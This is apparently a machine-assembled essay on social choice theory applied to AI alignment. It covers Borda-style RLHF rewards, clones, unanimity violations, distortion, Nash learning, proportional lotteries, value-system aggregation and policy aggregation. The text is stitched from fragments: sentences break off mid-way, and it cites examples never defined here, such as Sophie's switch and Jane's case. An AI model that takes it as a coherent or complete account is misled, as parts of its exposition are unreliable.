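A Borda rule may rank an answer that most people can accept above the majority's favourite. Suppose 51% of annotators rank the answers x, y, z and the other 49% rank them y, z, x. A majority prefers x to both y and z, but x wins only 51% of its comparisons. Since y wins 74.5%, it gets the highest reward. Many people would call y the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. Critics of Borda reply that it systematically favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

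Some developers use majority votes as the training labels and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The change can affect which answer wins, and in the example above it would put x first.

The strength of the penalty, λ, determines how much the rewards affect the answers users see. If the original model gives x, y and z equal probability, the rewards from A, B and C's votes change these probabilities to 50%, 31% and 19% at λ = 1. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.1, x gets 99%.

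### Paraphrases as clones

A Borda count recommended letting five people die because Sophie had two ways of flicking the switch. Language models routinely produce such near-identical options (clones) because they can word the same answer in many ways.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer x to both y and z, the other 40% prefer both to x, and 75% of all annotators prefer y to z. Then x wins 60% of its comparisons and y wins 57.5%. Adding a paraphrase of z to the candidates leaves x at 60% but raises y to 63.3%, because y also wins 75% of its comparisons with the paraphrase. The reward model now scores y above x, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

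Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, call a reward learning method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an answer to the candidates gives the original and the copy nearly the same reward and barely changes the rewards of all the other answers. Standard reward learning fails this test. To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. They multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers, and add a small term that keeps the rewards from growing too large. In the example, z and its paraphrase would share one answer's weight, and x would win again. The proof of robustness requires that annotators' preferences change smoothly between similar answers.

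This is the same idea as the measure over options that MacAskill and colleagues use, and it also leaves open which answers count as close, so someone must decide. For text, this usually means choosing an embedding, which represents each answer as a point in space, and a way to measure distance between the points. Two answers to a medical question that differ only in the word "not" might be close together under one embedding and far apart under another.

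### When a unanimous preference loses

A reward model that can give each answer any number always respects unanimity, meaning that if every annotator prefers y to z, y gets the higher reward. But a real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates every reward from the same parameters, and changing one answer's reward changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model can violate unanimity when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

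Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one annotator, shown here with numbers filled in. Three answers have two features each: a is (1, 0), b is (0, 0) and c is (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator values the first feature at 0.5 per unit and the second at 1, which makes a worth 0.5, c worth 0.05 and b worth 0. Training sets the reward model's own weights for the two features, which must form a vector of length 1. Weights in the annotator's proportions would rank all three answers correctly. But the loss is lowest at roughly (1, 0.06), because those weights widen a's lead over the other two, and two of the three comparisons involve a. With these weights c's reward is about −0.09 and b's is 0, so the reward model ranks b above c even though its only annotator prefers c.

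Disagreements among annotators keep the weights small, much as an explicit length limit would. On a disputed pair, a large gap between the rewards raises the loss for every comparison that went the other way, so minimizing the loss restrains the weights. The fit then gives priority to the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features.

Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Changing the data helps. If the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, a reward that is a weighted sum of features respects unanimity under some further assumptions. However, this reward can still contradict a consistent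 majority ranking.

They treat the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. This makes the failure easier to take seriously, because three principles will often agree unanimously, while hundreds of annotators rarely do. A failure then means giving a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often real reward models produce them.

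### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect fit to the comparisons would not show which answer has the highest total utility. Suppose 32.4% of annotators prefer y to z by 4 units, the rest prefer z to y by 1 unit, and each chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The first group picks y 98% of the time and the second 27%, so y wins 50% of comparisons overall, and its average utility is 0.62 higher than z's. If the preferences were reversed, the win rate would still be 50%, but z's average utility would be 0.62 higher. A developer who sees only the win rate cannot tell these two populations apart, however many comparisons they collect.

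This happens because σ flattens as the gap grows. Going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of picking the better answer, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 3, so strong preferences have too little effect on the average win rate. If the chance rose in a straight line with the gap, the average win rate would determine the average gap.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this loss of information can cost. They use distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a rule achieves. In their model everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). The number β is the same for everyone, and a higher β means more consistent choices. The key quantity is

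d(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If each person makes one comparison and there are many answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below d(β), even with infinitely many people. Borda, which is what RLHF amounts to when there is no penalty, has a distortion of at most d(β)². Its true value lies somewhere between the two, and for large β it is at least about β.

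| β | Chance that someone picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any rule | Upper bound for Borda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. An annotator who sometimes wavers between two options shows that the gap between them is small. This information is lost when voters always pick their favourite, and Borda's distortion is then infinite.

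The limit for all rules comes from a population with two groups. A small minority values one answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values that answer at 0 and each of the others at some tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits 50–50, so a rule can pick the minority's answer only by chance, even though that answer has d(β) times the average utility of the others.

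The penalty for moving away from the original model can make RLHF's distortion far worse. Suppose β = 10 and there are three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but three people in ten thousand value b at 1 and a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because those few people prefer it. If c is about 22,000 times as common in the comparisons as a or b, the comparisons with c almost entirely determine the rewards of a and b, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the original model almost never writes c and the penalty prevents it from learning to, training will move probability from a to b, whose average utility is more than 300 times lower. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

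In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied that the data are more at fault than the method. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) The example works only because c dominates the comparisons and is nearly absent from the model's own answers. They study a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and find that in a representative case its distortion is roughly β times B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the original model. If the frequency and probability match, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They conclude that RLHF is a decent utilitarian method. This seems right if a developer collects comparisons on the model's own answers, but much less so if the developer reuses comparisons of another model's answers.

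Language model leaderboards have a related problem. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes, so its top model is a Borda winner. The ranking depends on which pairs visitors see, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

Distortion averages different people's utilities, so it requires a common scale, which the shared β supplies. If B picks y over z more consistently than A does, the model assigns B a larger utility difference between the two, even if B is only a more careful reader. In the example of the three AI systems, this means setting the exchange rate w by how noisy each system's choices are. Someone who rejects that way of comparing people has little reason to care whether a rule's distortion is 2.5 or 6.4.

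Richer data doesn't remove the need to compare utilities between people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recovering average utility by also recording how long annotators take to choose, on the theory that strong preferences produce quick choices. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, which the paper acknowledges is equivalent to assuming a common β. It would therefore treat a hasty annotator's choices as strong preferences.

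Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that developers can estimate each person's utilities separately. They then maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, which they justify by Harsanyi's theorem. Whoever runs the training has to set the weights explicitly.

### Keeping the pairwise votes

Another response is to use majority preferences instead of scores. Giving each answer a single score always produces a ranking, but majority preferences can form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That depends on how the annotators' rankings are distributed.

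Majority preferences among three answers can form a cycle. Suppose 45% of annotators rank the answers x, y, z, 30% rank them z, x, y, and 25% rank them y, z, x. Then x beats y by 75% to 25%, y beats z by 70% to 30%, and z beats x by 55% to 45%. The margins are 50, 40 and 10 points.

A maximal lottery settles this with a random draw. Imagine a game in which two players each name an answer, and the first player wins the margin by which annotators prefer their answer to the other player's. If the answer loses, the player pays the margin instead. This is a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Naming x every time would be a mistake, because the opponent would name z. The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent names. In this case it gives x 40%, y 10% and z 50%:

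- against x: 10% × (−50) + 50% × 10 = 0
- against y: 40% × 50 + 50% × (−40) = 0
- against z: 40% × (−10) + 10% × 40 = 0

In any cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, answer z gets the highest probability here even though it has the lowest Borda score of the three, with an average win rate of 42.5%. This happens because x beats y heavily but loses to z only narrowly, so it takes a lot of z to offset x's advantage over a little y.

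If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Adding an exact copy of an answer changes nothing, but adding a near-copy can affect the lottery, no matter how close it is to the original.

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, in which the players are language models instead of answers. The developers train a model to predict which of two answers an annotator would prefer. They then have the language model play against versions of itself and reward it for answers that beat its opponent's. A penalty keeps both players close to the original model. Without the penalty, the result for each prompt is a maximal lottery. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that no other model that gives a single answer can win more than half of its comparisons against the resulting model.

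That property also gives Nash learning the best possible distortion. Its model wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. A model that does that well against the best one can't have an average utility more than d(β) times lower. Gölz and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the original model, the strength of the penalty or the mix of comparisons, so it holds even in the example with the three devotees in ten thousand. Someone who rejects the shared β would lose this guarantee but could still run the method, which needs only the votes.

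### When 51% takes everything

Suppose 51% of annotators prefer x and 49% prefer y. Without a penalty, RLHF and Nash learning both produce a model that always answers x. If two in every hundred annotators switched to y, the model would always answer y. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object both to always giving the majority's answer and to how small a shift in opinion can reverse it. They propose that an answer's probability should be roughly proportional to the share of people who like it best.

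A proportional lottery, which picks a person at random and selects their favourite answer, would do this exactly. But pairwise votes do not reveal people's favourites. Every pair splits evenly if half the annotators rank the answers x, y, z and half z, y, x, and also if half rank them y, x, z and half z, x, y. Yet y is the favourite of half the annotators in the second population and of none in the first.

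The votes do limit what share of people can rank a given answer first. Everyone who ranks x first prefers it to each rival, so their share can't exceed the lowest share of votes x gets against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and make each answer's probability proportional to it. In the cycle above, the limits are 45% for x, 25% for y and 30% for z, which happen to equal the actual shares of first choices.

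| Rule | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of first choices | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| RLHF without a penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Proportional to u | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The method is usually less exact. With A, B and C as annotators, the limits are 2/3 for x and 1/3 each for y and z, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. The method gives y a quarter even though it is nobody's favourite. In general, each group's favourite gets at least the group's share divided by the sum of the limits. The sum here is 4/3, so each favourite gets at least three quarters of its group's share. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the votes alone.

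The rule also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group with share s can't push its favourite's probability above (1 + s)/2, so a group of 20% can't push it above 60%. This limit is weak, but RLHF and Nash learning have no comparable one. A proportional lottery protects better against lying, since nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. A rule that always gives a Condorcet winner all the probability leaves none for other answers, so it cannot also guarantee every group some fraction of its share. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards the answers with the highest u. When the setting is at its maximum, their rule becomes the Simpson–Kramer method from Jane's case.

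They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and then on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One language task had ten questions about favourite colours and 1,000 simulated annotators. The other used Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of 52,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups of annotators who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The win rate is measured against a random film in the film task and against the untrained model in the language tasks. The last column gives the lowest ratio, across groups, of the probability of a group's favourite to the group's share of the population.

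| Task | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films | RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional to u | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Colours | Proportional to u | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Expertise | Proportional to u | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |
| Style | Proportional to u | 0.840 | 0.501 |

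For films, each group got at least about half its share, but the win rate dropped by 18 percentage points. In the same task, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning, and less than 0.001 under a slightly sharpened version of the proportional rule. The language results were weaker. In the colour task, some group still got less than a tenth of its share, and for expertise the gain over DPO was too small for me to put much weight on it. Kim and colleagues attribute the unclear results on Alpaca-GPT4 to noise in GPT-4.1's classification of the answers, and call their findings initial evidence.

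Whether proportionality is desirable depends on the kind of disagreement. It suits conflicts of interest, such as which film to recommend, but not conflicts of judgement. If a tenth of people are wrong about the safe dose of a drug, a proportional model gives their wrong answer a tenth of the time. The rule also counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second may get very little probability.

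### Conflict within one annotator

All of these methods assume that each annotator has a definite preference between any two answers. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this assumption in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They model a single person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking of the possible decision rules, and do not assume that the priorities can be traded off against each other. In this model, the problem of aggregating without a common scale arises within each annotator, before different people's preferences are combined.

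The running example is an automated vehicle that has to spare one of two groups. Someone may want it to save as many people as possible and also to save their own family. If one group has a thousand strangers and the other includes their mother, they may have no settled answer. If they are forced to choose, an answer is recorded anyway, and the Bradley–Terry model treats their hesitation as evidence that the two options are about equally good. But being torn between a thousand people and one's mother is very different from not caring whether the vehicle hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

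Some priorities also concern the rule as a whole and don't settle any single case. For example, a person may not want the vehicle to harm one group disproportionately often. Whom it should spare in one accident then depends on whom it spares in all the others, which the annotator isn't told. Flanigan and Si prove that a developer can't detect the most strongly global priorities from comparisons of single cases, even if the developer knows in advance that people might have them. Less global priorities do affect the answers, but the usual methods wrongly treat their effects as inconsistency.

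In simulations where people could report that they were undecided, the learning algorithm often needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences accurately. This option only helps with conflicts that arise within a single case. To learn people's priorities about the whole rule, Flanigan and Si suggest asking them directly what they care about and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

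## Combining value systems by their weights or by the actions they choose

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly what they care about, which is already the starting point of a small field called value inference. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, describe its three steps. Researchers work out which values matter for a decision, estimate how important each value is to each person, and combine the results into one value system for the group, which a government or an AI system can then use to choose between actions. Researchers can base the last step on the importance people give to their values or on the actions those values favour, and the two methods sometimes lead to different decisions.

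In a master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) builds a value system from a set of values, a judgement function for each value, and a list of weights. The judgement function v gives every action a number from −1 to 1 for how far it harms or promotes the value. (Another function rates not doing the action, which the examples below leave out.) The weights w are positive, add up to 1, and express how important each value is to the person. An action's score is then

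J(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a).

People may give the same value different judgement functions. Some associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun, and a consensus halfway between them might match nobody's idea of security. Abia Alonso's thesis therefore gives all members the same judgement functions and lets only their weights differ. Where members disagree about what a word means, it splits the word into separate values, such as private and collective security. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also hold that members' value systems can be compared only if the members agree on what the values mean.

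Weights are harder to determine than the formula suggests. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) infers them from simulated behaviour, including drivers' route choices. The values in the driving task are correlated, so it is difficult to tell which of them a driver is acting on.

### Why average weights depend on units

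The shared judgements and the rule that weights add up to 1 take the place of a common scale. But the rule has a clear meaning only once someone fixes the units for each value. Suppose two council members, Ana and Ben, weigh nature, in hectares preserved, against savings, in millions of euros. Ana's weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so a hectare is worth €1 million to her. Ben's are 0.9 and 0.1, so a hectare is worth €9 million to him. With the average weights, 0.7 and 0.3, a hectare is worth €2.33 million.

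Now the council measures nature in blocks of ten hectares. To make the same choices as before, Ana needs weights in the ratio 10 to 1, and Ben in the ratio 90 to 1. When each member's weights are scaled to add up to 1, the averages are 0.949 for nature and 0.051 for money, which implies a price of €1.86 million per hectare. A plan to preserve ten hectares for €20 million passes with the old units and fails with the new ones, although neither member has changed their mind. With other units, the price can be anywhere between €1.8 million and €5 million.

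Restricting judgements to the range from −1 to 1 fixes the units only by convention, because someone must still decide how many hectares count as a 1.

### Combining exchange rates

The price of a hectare is an exchange rate between two values, so the council could combine the rates instead of the weights. In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) study voters who state these rates for environmental harms, for example how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as burning a gallon of petrol. For a single rate, the median is attractive. If voters prefer rates closer to their own, the median is the Condorcet winner, as Duncan Black showed, and no group of voters can gain by misreporting.

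With three harms, the medians may contradict each other.

| | Bags of trash per gallon | Square metres of forest per bag | Square metres of forest per gallon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but the median answers are not. By the medians, a gallon is as bad as two bags and a bag is as bad as two square metres, so a gallon should be as bad as four square metres. But the median answer when voters compare gallons and square metres directly is two. Arithmetic means are also inconsistent, since they imply 2.78 square metres per gallon and the mean direct answer is 2.67.

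Conitzer and colleagues look for the consistent set of rates that disagrees least with the voters. Adding up the plain differences between rates is a bad way to measure disagreement because the largest numbers dominate. In one of their examples, measuring forest in units 10,000 times smaller changes the rate between petrol and trash from 1.5 to 2, although that rate doesn't involve forest.

Taking the differences between logarithms solves this. Changing the unit multiplies every voter's rate for a pair by the same factor, which adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves the differences unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues prove that no other rule of this type both measures disagreement on every pair independently of units and picks the median when there are only two activities. The rule can leave ties. In the example above, the group could raise the direct rate to 4, or keep it at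 2 and lower either of the other two rates to 1.

Averaging the logarithms of Ana's and Ben's rates would similarly price a hectare at €3 million, whatever units are used. But a refusal to trade has no logarithm, so these methods can't include a voter who wouldn't give up a forest for any amount of petrol.

### The regression method

Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed a method that combines the value systems themselves. In 2025 it was still the only published one, according to Abia Alonso and colleagues. It chooses the consensus that minimises

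(d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ)^(1/p),

where dᵢ is the distance between the consensus and member i's value system. The parameter p, which is at least 1, sets how much extra influence the members furthest from the consensus get.

Suppose three members give the numbers 5, 9 and 10. At p = 1, the method minimises the sum of the distances and gives the median, 9. At p = 2, it gives the mean, 8. At p = ∞, only the largest distance counts, so the consensus is 7.5, halfway between the extremes. If the lowest number fell from 5 to 1, the median would stay at 9, but the halfway point would drop to 5.5.

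The literature calls p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. These names overstate the resemblance, because a distance between weights is not a loss of utility, and adding or comparing different members' distances assumes that they are on the same scale. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a small minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps. But p = ∞ protects people with unusual values, which a wheelchair user may not have.

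### Fitting the consensus to actions

Abia Alonso compares fitting the consensus to the members' weights with fitting it to their scores for actions. The second, action-oriented method takes the difference between the consensus score and each member's score for each action, raises it to the power p, and chooses the weights that minimise the sum over all members and actions.

In the thesis's example, three people each care about a single value: individual freedom, the environment or efficient transport. The only action is commuting by car, which freedom supports (+1) and the other two values oppose (−1 each). Fitting the weights gives each value a third for every p, and car commuting scores −0.33. (At p = 1, any other weights fit equally well.) Fitting the scores gives different results:

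| p | Freedom | Environment | Efficient transport | Score for car commuting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

At p = 1, the outcome is exactly what the two opponents of cars want, but at p = ∞ the two together have no more influence than the one supporter.

The two methods agree at p = 2 because scores are weighted sums, so averaging the weights also averages the scores. The thesis proves that they also agree whenever there are two members or two values. Fitting scores therefore doesn't solve Ana and Ben's problem with units.

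It also doesn't guarantee that the consensus makes the choices its members would make. Take a member who scores two actions 0.50 and 0.40. A consensus that scores them 0.44 and 0.46 is a much closer fit than one that scores them 0.90 and 0.10, but only the second picks the same action as the member. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a stricter principle, minimal decision divergence, which compares the decisions themselves. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money, the consensus would have to fund nearly the same projects as each citizen's own value system. They leave the construction of such a method to future work. (Members could also vote directly on complete behaviour policies, without any consensus on values.)

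### A test on 36 countries

Abia Alonso tried both methods on the 2017 wave of the European Values Study, a survey with usable answers from about 50,000 people in 36 countries. Each country counts as one member. Its weights for religiosity and permissiveness depend on how many of its respondents call religion important, and its weights for liberalism and conservatism depend on how many place themselves on the left or the right. The judgements come from how these groups view divorce and same-sex parents across Europe. The last two columns give the scores calculated from the published weights and judgements.

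| Method | Religiosity | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism | Divorce | Same-sex parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, p = 1 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Scores, p = 1 | 0.280 | 0.230 | 0.227 | 0.263 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Both, p = 2 | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Weights, p = ∞ | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
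| Scores, p = ∞ | 0.257 | 0.090 | 0.341 | 0.312 | 0.22 | −0.07 |

The thesis highlights the big changes at p = ∞, where fitting scores instead of weights cuts permissiveness from 0.215 to 0.090 and puts liberalism first, but the scores for the two actions barely change. With four weights and only two actions, many sets of weights lead to the same scores. Weights of 0.35, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.21, which put religiosity first, would fit just as well as those in the last row. The action-oriented method can therefore determine how the group should judge these two actions but not what the group values. Using its weights to judge a third action would mean relying on an arbitrary choice of weights.

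### Several agreements instead of one

A consensus between very different members may suit none of them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lets members form groups with separate agreements. Each member starts with their own judgements and weights and sets a limit on how far an agreement may depart from them. The algorithm repeatedly moves each member's position towards those of linked members, while pulling it back towards the original. It cuts a link when two positions are further apart than either member's limit allows. Each group that remains linked settles on a shared value system.

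Within each group, the agreement maximises the sum of the members' utilities. Each member's utility falls with the squared distance between the agreement and their own position, and the distance counts for more on values they care about. Moving a judgement by one point lowers utility by 6.25 units for someone who gives the value a weight of 0.6, and by 1.56 for someone who gives it 0.2. The formula therefore determines how much one member's loss counts against another's, and a different formula could produce different agreements.

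One test used a participatory value evaluation from 2020, in which residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân rated six energy policies and gave their reasons. The data covered 876 people and five values, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set the limits at the quartiles and maximum of the distances between participants.

| Limit | Groups | Average distance between members' judgements | Average distance between members' weights |
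| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

At the first quartile there were 45 groups, many with only one person. The regression method at p = 1 left some participants with much lower utility than any of the new agreements did. At p = ∞ it kept everyone's utility from the agreed judgements between −12.33 and −8, but most people did worse than under the new method.

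In the European Values Study, this time with only religiosity and permissiveness as values, setting the limit at the median split the 36 countries into two groups. One group, mostly Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity, and the other, mostly Western European, leaned towards permissiveness. Setting the limit at the first quartile gave 11 groups, and setting it at the third quartile gave one.

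More groups naturally fit better, since 876 groups of one would fit perfectly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who also learn one value system per group, therefore use two measures. The first counts how many of the members' pairwise preferences their group's value system reproduces. The second is how much the two most similar groups differ, which penalises needless splitting. Both depend only on which option is preferred, so they are scale-invariant.

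Several agreements are useful if each group can have its own policy, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different parts of the municipality. But some decisions apply to everyone. The municipality must either become the Netherlands' supplier of sustainable energy or not, and with eight groups, this policy was the best for one group and the worst for another.

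### Majorities on reasons and on actions

Combining reasons and combining decisions can give opposite answers even without weights or units. Suppose three AI systems should release a document only if it is both useful and safe.

| | Useful? | Safe? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System 2 | Yes | No | No |
| System 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

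A majority of the systems finds the document useful and a majority finds it safe, so by their own rule the systems should release it. But a majority opposes releasing it. This is the discursive dilemma, which Kornhauser and Sager discussed in 1993 for courts with several judges. Conitzer and colleagues compare their inconsistent medians to this dilemma.

The systems disagree about facts here, so we can compare how often each procedure makes mistakes. Suppose each system is right 80% of the time on each question, independently of the others. If the document is useful and safe, voting on the two questions releases it 80% of the time, while voting on the action releases it only 70% of the time. If it is useful but unsafe, voting on the questions releases it 9.3% of the time, and voting on the action 6.9%. Voting on the action is therefore better if releasing an unsafe document is much worse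 than withholding a good one.

### Weights that change with the action

All the methods so far give a value or a theory the same weight for every action. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences in moral theories should depend on the situation. For instance, a theory that relies on predicting consequences deserves less credence when a robot has no time to predict them. Because some actions are harder to assess than others, they adjust the credences separately for each action. One of their methods multiplies each credence by a reliability factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

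This can override a unanimous preference. In the paper's example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either the insulin in the left room or the patient in the right one. Under act utilitarianism, the robot calculates the consequences of each action, while under two-level utilitarianism it normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when the rules fall short. Act utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and two-level utilitarianism with 0.4. Giving act utilitarianism a reliability factor of 0.1 in the right room changes these credences to 0.13 and 0.87 for that room only.

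| | Credence, left | Score, left | Credence, right | Score, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right. It would go left if it applied either pair of credences to both rooms. Szabo and Modgil prove that such cases exist for a broad class of rules, including the standard one of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit a higher share of women than men in every department but a lower share overall, because women apply more often to the most selective departments. They think aggregation should take context into account, and that the violation isn't necessarily a defect.

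On a less favourable reading, the right room wins because the adjustment moves credence to the theory that happens to give both rooms higher scores. If we subtract 3 from both of that theory's scores, which only rescales them, the left room wins by 1 to 0.

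## Voting over an agent's whole course of behaviour

Unlike the robot in the burning hospital, which makes one choice, most artificial agents make thousands in a row, and each choice affects which ones come next. People who disagree about what such an agent should do therefore have to settle its behaviour as a whole. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) treat every complete way of behaving as a candidate in an election. The paper's key idea is a way to rank these infinitely many candidates.

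### Rewards and what behaviour reveals about them

The paper models the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step, the current state and the robot's action determine the probability of each next state. A behaviour policy gives the robot's probability of taking each action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and a policy's return is its long-run average reward per step. (In another version, later steps count for less.) Each voter has their own reward function, but the states, actions and probabilities of moving between states are the same for everyone.

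Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, can't determine the function's scale. Multiplying a voter's rewards by a positive constant multiplies every policy's return by the same constant, so the voter's best policy stays the best. Adding up voters' reward functions therefore requires an exchange rate between them, like w in the example of the three AI systems.

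Behaviour can reveal even less than this. A and C would both always choose x, so someone who only watched them choose among x, y and z couldn't tell that they differ about y. Alamdari and colleagues assume that this inference has already succeeded. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, address this step by estimating a separate reward function for each party from comparisons that record who made them, and they bound the error this introduces into the final policy. But they then maximise the sum, product or minimum of the parties' returns, measured in units that come from the Bradley–Terry model.

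### A policy as a table of frequencies

Suppose a delivery robot is either at the depot or on the road. At the depot it can wait or leave, and from the road it always returns at the next step. If it leaves half the time when it is at the depot, in the long run it spends a third of its steps waiting, a third leaving and a third on the road. We can recover the policy from these frequencies by dividing the share of steps spent leaving (a third) by the share spent at the depot (two thirds), which gives one half.

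Alamdari and colleagues represent every policy by such a table of frequencies, called its occupancy measure. The frequencies can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the robot must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Because these conditions are linear, the possible tables form a shape with flat sides and no dents, called the occupancy polytope. For the delivery robot, this is a line segment, since the frequency of leaving can be anything from 0 to 1/2 and determines the other two frequencies. With one state and three actions, it is a triangle with a pure action at each corner and mixtures everywhere else.

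A policy's return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so the policies a voter likes exactly as much as a given one lie on a flat slice through the polytope, with the policies the voter likes less on one side. The policy's rank for that voter is the volume of that side as a share of the whole, which is the chance that the voter would like a randomly drawn policy less. Rescaling the voter's rewards doesn't move the slice, so the rank stays the same.

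Suppose A, B and C are voting on a robot that can mix x, y and z in any proportions. A values both y and a mixture of 60% x and 40% z at 6. The line between these two points divides the triangle of possible mixtures in two, and the part on z's side, which contains the mixtures A likes less than y, has 60% of the area. So y ranks at 0.6 for A. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.

### Four ways to use the ranks

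The volumetric Borda count adds up a policy's ranks. Pure x ranks at 1 for A and C and at 0 for B, so it wins with a total of 2, while y gets 1.6.

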